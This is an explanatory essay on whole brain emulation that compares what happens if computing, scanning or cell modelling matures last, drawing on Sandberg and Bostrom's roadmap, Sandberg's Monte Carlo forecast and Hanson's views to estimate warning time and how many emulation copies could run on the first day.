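# Does the order in which brain-emulation technologies mature change the risk of the transition?

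## What does brain emulation need, and what could go wrong when it arrives?

Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. An emulation is one running copy. Nobody has yet made an emulation of a human or any other mammal. The standard technical treatment is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford. The method it describes is to scan one brain's structure in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a computer.

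The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run an old machine's programs by reproducing how the old machine worked inside. A simulation only has to reproduce the outputs. Let x be the state of a brain, I its inputs and O its outputs. The state changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the brain if it starts in a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f once the states of the two systems are matched one to one. Taken strictly, this definition would exclude any chaotic system, because tiny differences between two copies grow until the copies diverge, and as few as three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a softer standard, that the emulation's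 error be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that met it would still diverge from the original brain, but only in ways that the brain's own noise could have produced.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

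In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science journalist John Horgan asked the economist Robin Hanson, who has written extensively on the social effects of emulation, roughly how anyone could copy a thing that nobody understands. Hanson answered with the old-computer analogy, in which a programmer can write an emulator for the computer without knowing how its software works. Likewise, emulating a brain would require knowing how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the whole brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom state the same hypothesis, saying that emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They add that researchers must still know enough about function to tell which data matter, and enough about behaviour to check whether the model works.

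The hypothesis also depends on scale separation. Somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions, there must be a level of detail below which the finer workings can be replaced by a summary without changing what the brain does. Computers have such a level, which is why an emulator can copy bits and ignore electric currents. Turbulent fluids don't, and if brains don't either, emulation fails.

### From a brain to a running model

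The most likely early methods destroy the brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals that lock its fine structure in place, then stain it so that cell membranes show up under a microscope. This process erases the brain's electrical activity at that moment and probably the memory of the period just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that more is lost, since people have recovered from comas and from near-drowning in cold water, where brain activity had stopped for a while.

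The next step in the roadmap is to cut the brain into slices 50 nanometres thick, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about that wide, and to image the slices by electron microscope with 5-nanometre pixels. At that resolution, an image of a human brain would contain about 10<sup>21</sup> points. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated how long this would take with machines they thought achievable within a decade or so. Slicing one brain would take a thousand cutting machines, each ten times faster than the best of 2008, three and a half years. Imaging it would take a thousand microscopes, each with a thousand electron beams, nearly four more years, assuming that only a tenth of the tissue needs the full resolution.

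Software then has to follow every fibre from slice to slice and find every synapse, the junction where one cell signals to another. In 2008 people did much of this by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A human brain contains over 10<sup>15</sup> cubic micrometres, which would take one person working nonstop about 160 billion years, so the work has to be automated.

The result is a wiring diagram that lacks the properties of the cells. Some of these properties are visible in the images. For example, synapses with a thick band on the receiving side mostly excite the next cell, while those with a thin band appear to inhibit it. Other properties leave no visible trace. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a particular receptor in the membrane, yet they look just like working ones in an electron micrograph. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating such properties from images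 the hardest and least understood step, and seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues still list it as unsolved. One remedy is to label the relevant molecules before imaging. Another is to record living brains as well, and learn from small animals how structure relates to activity.

Running the model also requires a simulated or robotic body and surroundings, but these need few resources compared with the brain. The model must also include the rules by which synapses change. Without them, the emulation would be confused and unable to form lasting memories.

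### How much detail is enough

Nobody knows whether scale separation occurs, or at which level, so the roadmap lists eleven candidate levels and estimates the demands of most of them. The figures below are its 2008 estimates for one human brain running at normal speed. FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second.

| Level of detail | What the model keeps track of | Memory, terabytes | Processing, FLOPS |
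|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | Connections, firing, changing synapse strengths | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, voltages and currents in each small stretch of a cell | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Metabolism | Also about a hundred kinds of small molecule in each compartment | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Proteins | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
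| Single molecules | Position and motion of every molecule | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> |

These estimates come from simple, rough arithmetic. The electrophysiology estimate is based on 10<sup>15</sup> compartments, each needing 1,000 operations 10,000 times a second, which gives 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second. The spiking estimate is based on 10<sup>15</sup> connections, each needing ten operations 1,000 times a second. That gives 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, so the printed figure of 10<sup>18</sup> is a mistake.

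An informal poll at the workshop put the required level somewhere in the first three rows, which span a factor of ten million in processing power. On the trends that Sandberg and Bostrom used, a million dollars would buy enough computing to model spiking neurons in 2019 based on supercomputer prices, or in 2042 based on the prices of ordinary machines. For metabolism, the dates were 2044 and 2087. So an unsettled fact about biology moves the computing date by 25 years or more. It also moves the scanning date, because a model that requires data on proteins needs a scan that can detect them, and finer electron microscope images would help little.

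Some lower estimates of the computing power required are for matching the brain's abilities, not for emulating a particular brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS, which is for a machine that matches the brain's competence in a brain-like way but need not copy anyone's brain. Memory is also a constraint. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) estimates that storing the strengths of a human brain's synapses alone would take about 1,000 terabytes. Researchers have built models at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, such as the simulator in *CerebroSim* (2026), but these are not emulations because there is no scan of a whole human brain at synaptic resolution for them to copy.

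### Three technologies

Most writers group what brain emulation needs into three technologies, though they divide them differently. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) bases its forecast on hardware, scanning and neuroscience. Hanson lists cheap computers, brain scans and models of each type of brain cell.

| | Recording the brain | Turning the record into a model | Running the model |
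|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Scanning | Interpretation | Simulation |
| Sandberg | Scanning | Neuroscience | Hardware |
| Hanson | Brain scans | Cell models | Computers |

Reading a scan is the hard item to classify. Sandberg and Bostrom put it under interpretation, together with the mathematical models of neurons. Sandberg puts it under neuroscience, including the computer vision. Hanson, in a talk on the economics of emulation, treats it as a step that comes after obtaining all three technologies, in which one fits the details of the scan to the cell models and connects the cells as they were in the original.

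From here on, *scanning* means recording the structure of a whole brain, and any other information needed, at the required resolution. It includes tracing the wiring through the images, which is needed to establish how the brain is connected. *Cell modelling* means knowing how each type of cell and synapse turns inputs into outputs, and how to infer those properties from a scan. *Computing power* means the processing, memory and bandwidth needed to run the finished model at an affordable price.

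Other sources divide the technologies differently. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) counts the simulated body and environment as a fourth technology. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* leaves out the computer and lists only scanning and "functionalization", which is roughly cell modelling. Zanichelli and colleagues list the recording of live brain activity separately. Alstott (2014) raises a more serious worry in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, pointing out that emulation depends on a network of prerequisite technologies and that most forecasts consider only part of it. One of the technologies they leave out could be slow to mature. The three headings used here are a convenience, and a delay in preserving tissue, for example, would count as a delay in scanning.

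### What arrival would change

A working emulation would be a mind stored as a file that its owner could copy, and most of the consequences follow from that. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines training one emulation for a job and then making a million copies of it. He expects that cheap emulations would displace humans from most jobs and that the economy might then double every few weeks. He told Horgan that most of the workers would descend from a few hundred people. A person whose scan is the source of many copies is called a template.

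An emulation could also run faster than a living brain, given enough hardware and a way to split the work among many processors. At a speed-up of 100, it would do a year's thinking in under four days. If it came to harm, it could start again from a copy saved the day before, which no human worker, soldier or ruler can do.

Emulations could have these economic and political effects if they can fill human social roles, such as jobs, regardless of whether they are conscious or whether a copy is the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom separate that practical question from the questions of consciousness and identity. Price matters more, and Sandberg reckons that an emulation would begin to compete with human workers at a cost of around a million dollars.

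Transition risk is the chance that the arrival of emulation leads to war, seizure of power, mass dispossession, or loss of control to later, more powerful AI. A government or company with many fast, loyal copies might use them to take over, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. People who depend on wages could lose them without owning any of the new wealth, and the emulations themselves might suffer. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds that digital people need not age or die, so whoever is in charge early could entrench their values for a very long time, at worst through a stable totalitarian state.

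The danger from later AI has two sources. First, research towards emulation could teach engineers enough to build brain-inspired AI, which borrows the brain's principles without copying any one brain and so doesn't inherit a known person's character. Second, other forms of AI might still overtake a successful emulation. 80,000 Hours argue that the world would then have gone through two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one. They also see reasons for hope, mainly that emulations might keep human motives and that emulated worms and other simple animals would give some warning. They admit that humans' record of using power weakens the first reason.

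How much warning there is, and how many copies can run once the first one works, may depend on the order of events. The three technologies have different backers. Mass markets pay for better computers whether or not anyone wants an emulation, while large-scale scanning and the reading of cell properties depend on research grants and a small number of specialists. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it unlikely that all three would mature together. In Sandberg's model the date of the first emulation is simply the latest of three dates:

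T(emulation) = max(T(computing), T(scanning), T(cell modelling))

The technology that sets that date is the last to mature, and the other two may have been good enough for decades by then. The formula gives only a date, and the dispute is over whether the danger of the same emulation, arriving in the same year, depends on which of the three technologies matures last.

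## What would happen if computing, scanning or cell modelling came last?

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap argues in a single paragraph that order matters. If computing power comes last, they expect researchers to emulate larger and larger animals as computers improve, giving society time to get used to the idea that humans are next. If scanning resolution, image interpretation or neuron simulation comes last, powerful computers will already be available. The field could then move quickly from simple brains to complex ones, in small projects on fairly small computers, and take everyone by surprise. Sandberg and Bostrom add that money can end a shortage of computers or of machines that scan tissue fast enough, so investors and governments would largely decide when emulation arrives if either came last.

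They don't explain why scanning speed belongs with computing while scanning resolution belongs with neuron models. The reason seems to be that a bigger brain needs more memory and processing and takes longer to slice and image. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a human has tens of billions, so a field that is short of computers or microscopes can emulate the worm long before the human. But a microscope that can't show which receptors a synapse has will fail on a worm's synapses as well as on a human's, and a wrong theory of how neurons respond may do the same. Nobody can emulate any brain until such a problem is solved, and then every brain for which the scan and the computer are ready becomes possible to emulate at about the same time.

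Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives a more general reason to expect a jump. Technology mostly improves in small steps, but people who emulate a brain are in effect stealing a finished design. She compares them to people living near an advanced civilization that keeps its nanotechnology locked up. They might get better at picking locks for years without obtaining any nanotechnology, then obtain a great deal at once. The comparison suits scanning and cell modelling better than computing, because half a scan is useless, whereas a computer with half the necessary processing power can still run the whole brain at half speed.

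### Computing last

If computing came last, neuroscientists could scan a human brain and turn the scan into a model before anyone could afford to run it. They could afford to run models of smaller brains in the meantime. The roadmap's sequence starts with a worm or another simple animal, followed by a snail or an insect that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal, and finally a human. Researchers could use the larger mammals to see how well memory, skill and individuality survive the process, and to study safety before emulating a person.

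The roadmap's figures suggest that a project with a fixed budget would wait roughly a decade between emulating a cat and emulating a human. In a blog post, *Bad Emulation Advance*, Hanson discusses IBM's announcement of a simulation with 10 trillion synapses, more than a cat has. The roadmap's figure for a human brain, 10<sup>15</sup> connections, is a hundred times as many. On the roadmap's price trend for supercomputers, computing becomes a hundred times cheaper in about seven years, and on its trend for ordinary machines in about thirteen.

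Human emulations would also begin slowly. Sandberg points out that the processing power needed is proportional to the emulation's speed, so a team willing to accept a slow emulation could have one earlier. A machine with enough memory but a hundredth of the processing power needed to match human speed would take more than three months to run one day of a person's thought. Such an emulation could hardly compete for jobs or fight a war, but it would show that the method works on people. Hanson expects the change to stay gradual after that, because the first emulations would be expensive and would take over jobs only as their costs fell.

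A project with enough money could shorten this period of warning. In Sandberg's forecast, a project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing. A team that had emulated a cat for $10 million could therefore emulate a human for $1 billion instead of waiting a decade for cheaper computing, and a large government or company could easily afford that. But it could not afford many more emulations at that price, so they would stay scarce for a while even if the warning were shorter.

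### Scanning last

Scanning can fall short in throughput, the amount of tissue the machines can process in a given time, or in resolution, the finest detail they record. Emulation requires enough resolution to record whatever molecules the model depends on.

A team can scan faster by buying more machines, because different machines can work on different pieces of tissue. Ten times the equipment that Sandberg and Bostrom imagined in 2008 would cut the scan of a human brain from about seven and a half years to nine months. Building that equipment would be a large industrial undertaking, but it would require no new discovery. Sandberg calls scanning "basically engineering" and compares it with the project to sequence the human genome. In his model, scanning succeeds about ten years after serious work begins, with a standard deviation of ten years.

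Smaller brains would come first here too, though the last stage might go quickly. A commenter in Grace's discussion recalled that the genome project spent most of its time improving its machines and sequenced the largest share of the genome in its final year. An outsider who judged the project by the share sequenced would have thought it badly behind until shortly before the end. Brain scanning could look the same to observers who track the size of the largest finished scan instead of the speed of the machines.

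A shortage of resolution is harder to end. If an essential property of synapses leaves no trace in an electron micrograph, more electron microscopes won't help. Somebody would have to invent a new kind of scan or combine existing ones, and funding could pay more laboratories to try but couldn't guarantee when one would succeed. After the invention, small brains would follow quickly. Human brains might still have to wait for enough of the new machines, and that delay could depend on funding.

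Tracing the wiring through the images can cause either kind of delay. More computers will help if the software is accurate but slow, but if it makes too many mistakes, researchers will need a better method, which might appear suddenly. This is presumably why Sandberg and Bostrom list image interpretation among the sudden cases.

When scanning comes last, computers and cell models are ready for the first human scan, and whoever owns the scan can start copying it at once. Sandberg therefore expects that many emulations might come from a few templates, and Hanson thinks there could be billions or even trillions of copies of the first person scanned. Models of cell types don't specify how the cells connect, so that information has to come from a scan or from some theory of how brains grow. A commenter on Hanson's post wondered why anyone would scan a person at all, since a sufficiently detailed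 brain model could start life as a baby, but such a model would still need that information. Researchers with good cell models and no human scan might still build generic brains from average data about the species. These wouldn't be emulations of anybody, but they would be an early sign that emulation was near.

### Cell modelling last

If cell modelling came last, computers would be cheap and laboratories might already have scans of whole human brains, but nobody could make a scan behave like a brain. The wait could be long, and Sandberg suggests that the breakthrough might come after society had long believed the field was making no progress and so wasn't worth monitoring.

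Sandberg also explains why forecasters would do badly at predicting progress in neuroscience. Progress depends on funding, luck, skill, and whether researchers happen to choose methods that suit a reality they don't yet know. Forecasters can't tell which past problems are similar until the field knows what sort of problem it has, and by then a forecast is of little use. His model therefore gives neuroscience a standard deviation of 30 years, three times the figure for scanning.

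Researchers published a complete map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986. Computing power was hardly an obstacle to modelling so few cells. But when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008, the field still lacked detailed electrical measurements of the worm's neurons, probably because they are so small and awkward to study. This is one animal with unusually inconvenient neurons, but it shows that cell modelling can lag behind scanning and computing for decades.

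If cell modelling came last, a laboratory that had worked out the cell models and held a stored human scan could perhaps run an emulation on machines it already owned. Unlike with computing last, there would be no giant construction project for journalists or foreign governments to notice.

### Hanson's ranking

In *Bad Emulation Advance*, a response to the IBM announcement, Hanson called the news big and bad because faster progress in computing makes it less likely that computing comes last, the order he prefers. IBM's simulation took 500 seconds to reproduce five seconds of activity and drew 1.4 megawatts. Meanwhile, the American military research agency DARPA was spending at least $40 million on a brain-like processor, aiming for a prototype that could simulate 10 billion neurons on less than a kilowatt.

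He prefers computing to come last because it improves steadily and because many competing producers sell computers, which makes unequal access less of a worry. He ranks scanning second because it also improves fairly gradually, but the industry is small, so a surprise investment could advance it abruptly. The first team to scan a human successfully might also gain great power unless it had made deals with its rivals. He ranks cell modelling worst because a sudden burst of insight could bring an unexpected transition and large inequalities of economic and military power, both between the competing teams and among the ordinary people who lose their work to emulations.

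In the summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts an "anticipated broad transition" if computers mature last, an anticipated narrow one if scans do, and an unanticipated narrow one if cell models do. Judging by the blog post, a broad transition involves many teams and people from early on. The book's policy advice fits the ranking, since it includes speeding up innovation in cell modelling.

Hanson's judgements closely match the roadmap's, except on scanning. He treats scanning as a single technology that develops gradually, so he expects people to see the transition coming. Sandberg and Bostrom would agree if the remaining problem were throughput, but they think the transition would come as a surprise if the problem were resolution. Their distinction seems better, because lacking a kind of measurement is more like lacking a theory than lacking a machine.

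| Last technology | Warning | Suddenness | Spare computing power at the start | Templates | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Emulated animals of growing size, then slow human emulations | Gradual, as prices fall | None | Possibly many | Computer prices, or a buyer who won't wait |
| Scanning throughput | Emulated animals of growing size | Depends on when the money arrives | Possibly large | Few at first | Investors and governments |
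| Scanning resolution | Little before the discovery | Fast for small brains; large ones may need more machines | Possibly large | Few at first | Discovery, then money |
| Cell modelling | Little before the discovery | Fast for any brain already scanned | Possibly large | As many as there are usable scans | Discovery |

In the templates column, the entry for scanning coming last follows Sandberg and Hanson, and the other entries are inferences. If scanning has been ready for years, laboratories could have scanned many people by the time emulation works, though they may not have bothered. In his summary, Hanson still calls the case where cell modelling comes last "narrow", perhaps because a single team might hold the crucial insight however many scans exist.

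### What money can buy

Sandberg and Bostrom ask at what point large companies would start to fund emulation, and what their money would achieve. If computing power or scanning throughput is the bottleneck, extra funding can scale up the facilities fairly easily, since a tenfold budget buys ten times as many microscopes. Funding helps much less if the bottleneck is understanding, because the additional neuroscientists may all pursue the same wrong idea.

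A technology that money would speed up may still go unfunded. Sandberg and Bostrom list handling large numbers of tissue blocks and scanning large volumes among the areas most in need of support, because hardly anyone outside emulation research wants them. Their list also includes automatically identifying cell types and synapses, and measuring function from images. These areas are also the hardest to forecast. Scanning throughput might therefore lag for decades, then catch up within a few years if one rich sponsor decided to fund it.

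Funding can also advance understanding to some extent. Sandberg and Bostrom describe an experiment that a funder could commission. Researchers would image a piece of nervous system they already understand, then test whether any method of interpretation can recover how it works from the images alone. They think this is potentially a well-defined research question. A failure would also be worth funding, because the field would learn early that electron microscopy is not enough and that it needs another kind of scan.

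They expect big investors to hold back until they see solid demonstrations of the key technologies and a plausible route to profit. A firm would also need some assurance that it would own what it developed. If the money comes late, after scientists have solved the fundamental problems, it will go into scaling up small demonstrations that already work. The transition would therefore be more abrupt with cell modelling last than it first appears, because large investment would begin only once money could remove the remaining obstacles.

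### Do the technologies wait for one another?

The three histories treat each technology as maturing on its own schedule, but Sandberg and Bostrom think most of the necessary capabilities are either independent or form clusters whose members help each other along. Better microscopes make image-processing software more useful, for example, and better neuron models create demand for faster computers. They see no obvious thresholds, and no single technology that has to be complete before the others can advance. Sandberg also admits that his model should perhaps include a feedback between scanning and neuroscience, since good scans would speed up the study of cells and vice versa.

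If progress in one technology speeds up the others, they should mature closer together, and whichever is ahead would build up less of a surplus. This seems right for scanning and cell modelling, which share laboratories and funders. But mass-market customers will keep paying for faster computers even if neuroscience stalls, so links between the technologies do little to prevent a surplus of computing power.

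A surplus of scans might never build up, however. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that slow progress in one area can hold back the others by reducing demand for their results and driving funding elsewhere. If cell modelling is stuck, few sponsors will pay for a complete scan of a human brain that nobody can interpret. When the modelling breakthrough came, there would be plenty of computers but no human scan, and perhaps too few microscopes to make one. Human emulation would have to wait for more scanning capacity, and the public would see emulations of flies and mice in the meantime. This is probably the best reason to doubt the most alarming version of the scenario. It would fail if medical or basic research had already paid for human scans, as it might for other reasons.

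Because there are no sharp thresholds, computing and cell modelling are also hard to separate. Early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet know which details they can leave out. Better theories could therefore reduce the computing power a team needs, though a team with poor theories could still succeed if its computers were powerful enough to simulate nearly everything. A breakthrough in cell modelling might produce models that need more computing power than is available, which would make computing the last technology at least until researchers learn to simplify them. Computing may also look inadequate for years and suddenly become adequate when somebody proves that a coarse model is enough.

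The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a related objection to Grace's picture of the lock. He saw a continuum between copying a brain and learning from it. As understanding grew, engineers could reproduce some features of human thought, borrow principles for other kinds of AI and reduce the computing an emulation needs, all before emulations were cheap enough to replace human workers. Grace accepted the continuum but replied that along much of it, a large part of the result still comes from copying well, so she would still expect a jump. Christiano also thought brain emulation was particularly likely to produce a jump. He thought the danger was greatest if imaging and computing became good enough while neuroscience stayed poor. By the same reasoning, he thought emulation was somewhat unlikely, because AI that learned from the brain would probably arrive earlier.

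### How much warning would animals give?

80,000 Hours hope that emulated worms would provide a warning, and they don't tie this hope to any order of technologies. But elsewhere in the same profile, they suppose that scanning and simulation would probably hold emulation back more than a lack of neuroscience would. If so, animals would indeed be emulated one by one. If cell modelling comes last, however, emulating a worm may depend on the same discovery as emulating a human.

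The time between the first worm emulation and the first human one would then depend largely on whether cell modelling has to be solved separately for each species. If the neurons of worms, flies, mice and humans each need years of separate measurement, worm emulation would come long before human emulation, and 80,000 Hours would be right even in the case least favourable to its view. If somebody instead finds a general way to read the properties of any neuron from its image, success with the worm would mean that most of the work on the mouse and the human was finished too. Nobody can yet say which is more likely.

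Sandberg and Bostrom divide the path to emulation into two phases. Researchers first develop the methods and combine them into an automated pipeline that turns a piece of tissue into a running model. The first emulations become possible only then, and the main task from that point is to scale up. Nearly all the warning from animal emulations therefore comes in the second phase. If the computers and scanning machines for a human brain are ready before the pipeline is, there is little left to scale up, so the warning is short.

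The interval between the first convincing animal emulation and the first human one could be anything from about a year to a decade or so, depending mainly on what was already in storage. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives some idea of the minimum. It estimates that preparing, slicing and scanning a human brain would take months, as would tests on mice and collecting data on how the cells function. These estimates assume that human-level AI already exists, and even then the paper concludes that emulation would probably take several years. A stored human scan would remove the scanning step, unless it lacked a molecular label that the new models needed. With the equipment imagined in 2008, the scan alone would take more than seven years.

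Computing last doesn't guarantee a long warning either. The animals can't appear until scanning and cell modelling are good enough for them, so if those two mature for all brains at about the same time,

warning = T(computing) − max(T(scanning), T(cell modelling))

where each T is the date at which that technology is good enough for a human. Suppose cell modelling matures in 2050, scanning is already good enough, and computing follows in 2052. Computing has come last, yet the public gets two years, and the worm, the mouse and the cat could all arrive in the first of them. The comfortable version of this history needs computing to be last by a wide margin. Sandberg thinks that adapting to emulation may take decades of early, worldwide effort, which is more than most of these intervals allow.

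People would also have to recognise the warning. IBM's simulation was not a copy of any particular cat, and anyone who took it for an emulated cat would have been alarmed far too soon. A few such false alarms could teach the public to ignore a real emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a test that would be harder to misread, in which researchers train a snail or an insect, scan it, and check whether the emulation still shows the trained response.

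Sandberg and Bostrom expect successful demonstrations to attract large investors, and the same demonstrations might persuade a legislature to act. Where throughput or computing is the remaining obstacle, that investment would shorten the time left to prepare. Governments that wanted decades to prepare would have to start before anyone had emulated a mammal, based on emulations of a worm or an insect.

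## How much spare computing power could there be on the first day?

If scanning or cell modelling comes last, computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and the first successful project may be able to afford many emulations at once. How many depends on how long the delay is and how fast prices fall. Sandberg's 2014 Monte Carlo model estimates both. It gives every unknown quantity a random value and calculates when emulation would arrive given those values. Sandberg ran it 100,000 times, with new values each time, and counted how often each outcome occurred.

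### How the model works

Each run starts with the level of detail that an emulation needs. The average is the roadmap's electrophysiology level, and most runs fall within about one level of it. The level determines the processing power required, which is about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second one level coarser than electrophysiology and 10<sup>25</sup> one level finer. The calculation leaves out memory because Sandberg thinks enough memory will very likely be available many years before enough processing power.

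The project's computing budget is then drawn at random from between $1 million and $1 billion. Every order of magnitude is equally likely, so a budget of $1 million to $10 million comes up as often as one of $100 million to $1 billion.

The price of computing comes from historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Each run fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of the data points, so computing power per dollar grows exponentially at first, then slows and stops. Sandberg chose this shape because physical limits must end the growth eventually. Computing is ready when the budget can buy the required processing power, which never happens if the curve flattens too early.

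Scanning and cell modelling both start when research moves from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains, at some point in the 30 years after 2014. Scanning then takes a normally distributed time with a mean and standard deviation of 10 years, and the model turns any negative value into a positive one. For cell modelling the standard deviation is 30 years. The first emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates.

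Suppose a run uses electrophysiology, which takes 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, and a budget of $100 million, which first covers that much computing in 2050 on the run's price curve. Research starts in earnest in 2030, scanning takes 12 years and cell modelling takes 35, so the first emulation arrives in 2065, when cell modelling is finished. If prices have halved every two years since 2050, an emulation costs about $550,000 by then, and $1 million will run nearly two.

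### Which technology came last in the model

Sandberg also tried an older set of price data, which the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, and a simple exponential curve with no ceiling.

| Price curve | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs in which emulation never arrives | Computing last | Cell modelling last | Scanning last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | 56% | 35% | 8% |
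| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None in principle | Generally | Seldom | Seldom |

The median dates assume that emulation eventually arrives. In the main version, the chance of an emulation before 2040 is 2.4%. The exponential curve gives later dates because it follows the long-term trend in prices and misses the faster progress after 2000. A steeper exponential would make computing ready sooner, so scanning and cell modelling would more often determine when emulation arrives.

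Computing comes last in most runs with one price dataset and in under a third with the other, but much of that difference comes from the runs in which emulation never arrives. The percentages for which technology comes last add up to about 100, so they evidently exclude those runs. Computing is the missing technology in all of them. If those runs were counted as computing coming last, its share would be 65% with the Koh and Magee data and 67% with the Nordhaus data.

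Leaving out runs that never reach a transition makes sense when assessing transition risk, but those runs fail only because the model permanently caps computing per dollar. Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, finds such a cap wildly implausible. He can believe that progress in computing will slow down, but not that costs will soon stop falling forever while artificial devices are still far more expensive than biological ones. He also objects that the model never lets project budgets grow, as if economic growth would stop too. If he is right, most of the failed runs would eventually succeed, with computing the last technology to mature.

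A commenter on the same blog defended the pessimistic runs, arguing that a computer has to calculate the behaviour of proteins, which a cell gets without any calculation. Brains might therefore always be more efficient than emulations of brains, even if other kinds of computing overtake them. This is plausible if an emulation has to track individual molecules, but much less so at the levels of detail most of the runs use.

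### Emulations per million dollars

Sandberg measures the surplus as "overshoot", the number of emulations someone could run for $1 million when emulation first works. He uses $1 million as the threshold for competing with human workers. Spread over five years, that is $200,000 a year before electricity, roughly the pay of a senior professional.

When computing comes last, the overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, but in the other cases it can be far larger. The densest half of the results is below 1,000, while the top quarter starts at several billion and the top tenth at 10<sup>16</sup>. The largest values occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after computing has been getting cheaper for decades. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible these cases are.

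The estimate of billions of copies can easily be reproduced from the median price curve, on which a dollar in 2100 buys 7.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> instructions per second. If one instruction is roughly equivalent to one of the roadmap's operations, $1 million would run about 77 billion emulations at the electrophysiology level. A breakthrough at the end of the century would therefore lead to billions of copies even if computing prices fell no faster than the median curve.

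The same hardware could instead run fewer emulations faster. The number of copies also depends on how much money or hardware the project has. At an overshoot of 1,000, a company that spends $1 billion could run a million copies, while a university laboratory with one $50,000 machine could run 50.

### A worked example with today's prices

Suppose the price of computing halves every two years. If computing is the last technology to mature and the first emulation costs $1 billion, the price has to fall by a factor of 1,000 before emulations cost $1 million each. That takes about ten halvings, or 20 years. Those years soften the transition, because emulations exist but are too expensive to replace ordinary workers.

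Now suppose that computing reaches the $1 million point on schedule, but cell modelling arrives 20 years later. Prices have halved ten more times by then, so $1 million runs about 1,000 copies on the first day. In general, if prices halve every d years and the first emulation costs C dollars,

cushion = d × log<sub>2</sub>(C / 1,000,000)

and if emulation arrives w years after the $1 million point, $1 million runs 2<sup>w/d</sup> copies.

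The example uses the largest budget in the model. The median budget, about $32 million, would leave a cushion of only ten years. A higher budget is more realistic if several groups are competing, because the group with the most money can afford an emulation first. A project willing to spend $10 billion would add nearly seven years to the cushion.

Two years is a reasonable halving time. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips between 2023 and 2025 bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation, which means a doubling every 1.7 years. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a doubling time of 2.07 years for the graphics chips used in machine learning. The newer rate shortens the cushion to 17 years and raises the number of copies after a 20-year wait to about 2,900. The uncertainty in that rate compounds over 20 years, so the ends of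 Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval, 36% and 66% a year, give about 470 and 25,000 copies.

Three years of data are also a weak basis for a two-decade forecast. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then a rapid rise as buyers moved to NVIDIA's newest generation of chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, with chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025, and treats arithmetic and memory separately.

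| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Years from $1 billion to $1 million | Copies per $1 million after 20 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year halving, as in the example | 41% | 20 | 1,000 |
| AI chip performance (Epoch AI) | 49% | 17 | 2,900 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 41% | 20 | 940 |
| 32-bit arithmetic (same) | 31% | 25 | 230 |
| Memory size (same) | 9% | 80 | 6 |
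| Memory bandwidth (same) | 8% | 92 | 4 |

Chip makers have concentrated on low-precision arithmetic because AI companies want it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best NVIDIA chips have become slower at 64-bit arithmetic since 2022. An emulation that needed high precision would benefit less from the AI boom than one would expect from the headline figures.

The last two rows of the table matter more because they cast doubt on the assumption that memory will be ready long before processing. According to the 2008 roadmap, a brain model made of spiking neurons needs 8,000 terabytes of memory. NVIDIA's H100 chip, which cost about $26,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, has 80 gigabytes, so holding one brain would take 100,000 chips, at a cost of $2.6 billion. The arithmetic for the same model would need only 1,000 to 10,000 chips. A model at the electrophysiology level would instead need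 more chips for arithmetic (millions) than for memory (125,000).

A simple brain would save a great deal of processing but very little memory, and each copy needs its own memory because its synapses change as it learns. The largest overshoots in the model depend on simple brains, so they are probably far too high. A project could use cheaper, slower memory to weaken the memory limit, but this would not remove it.

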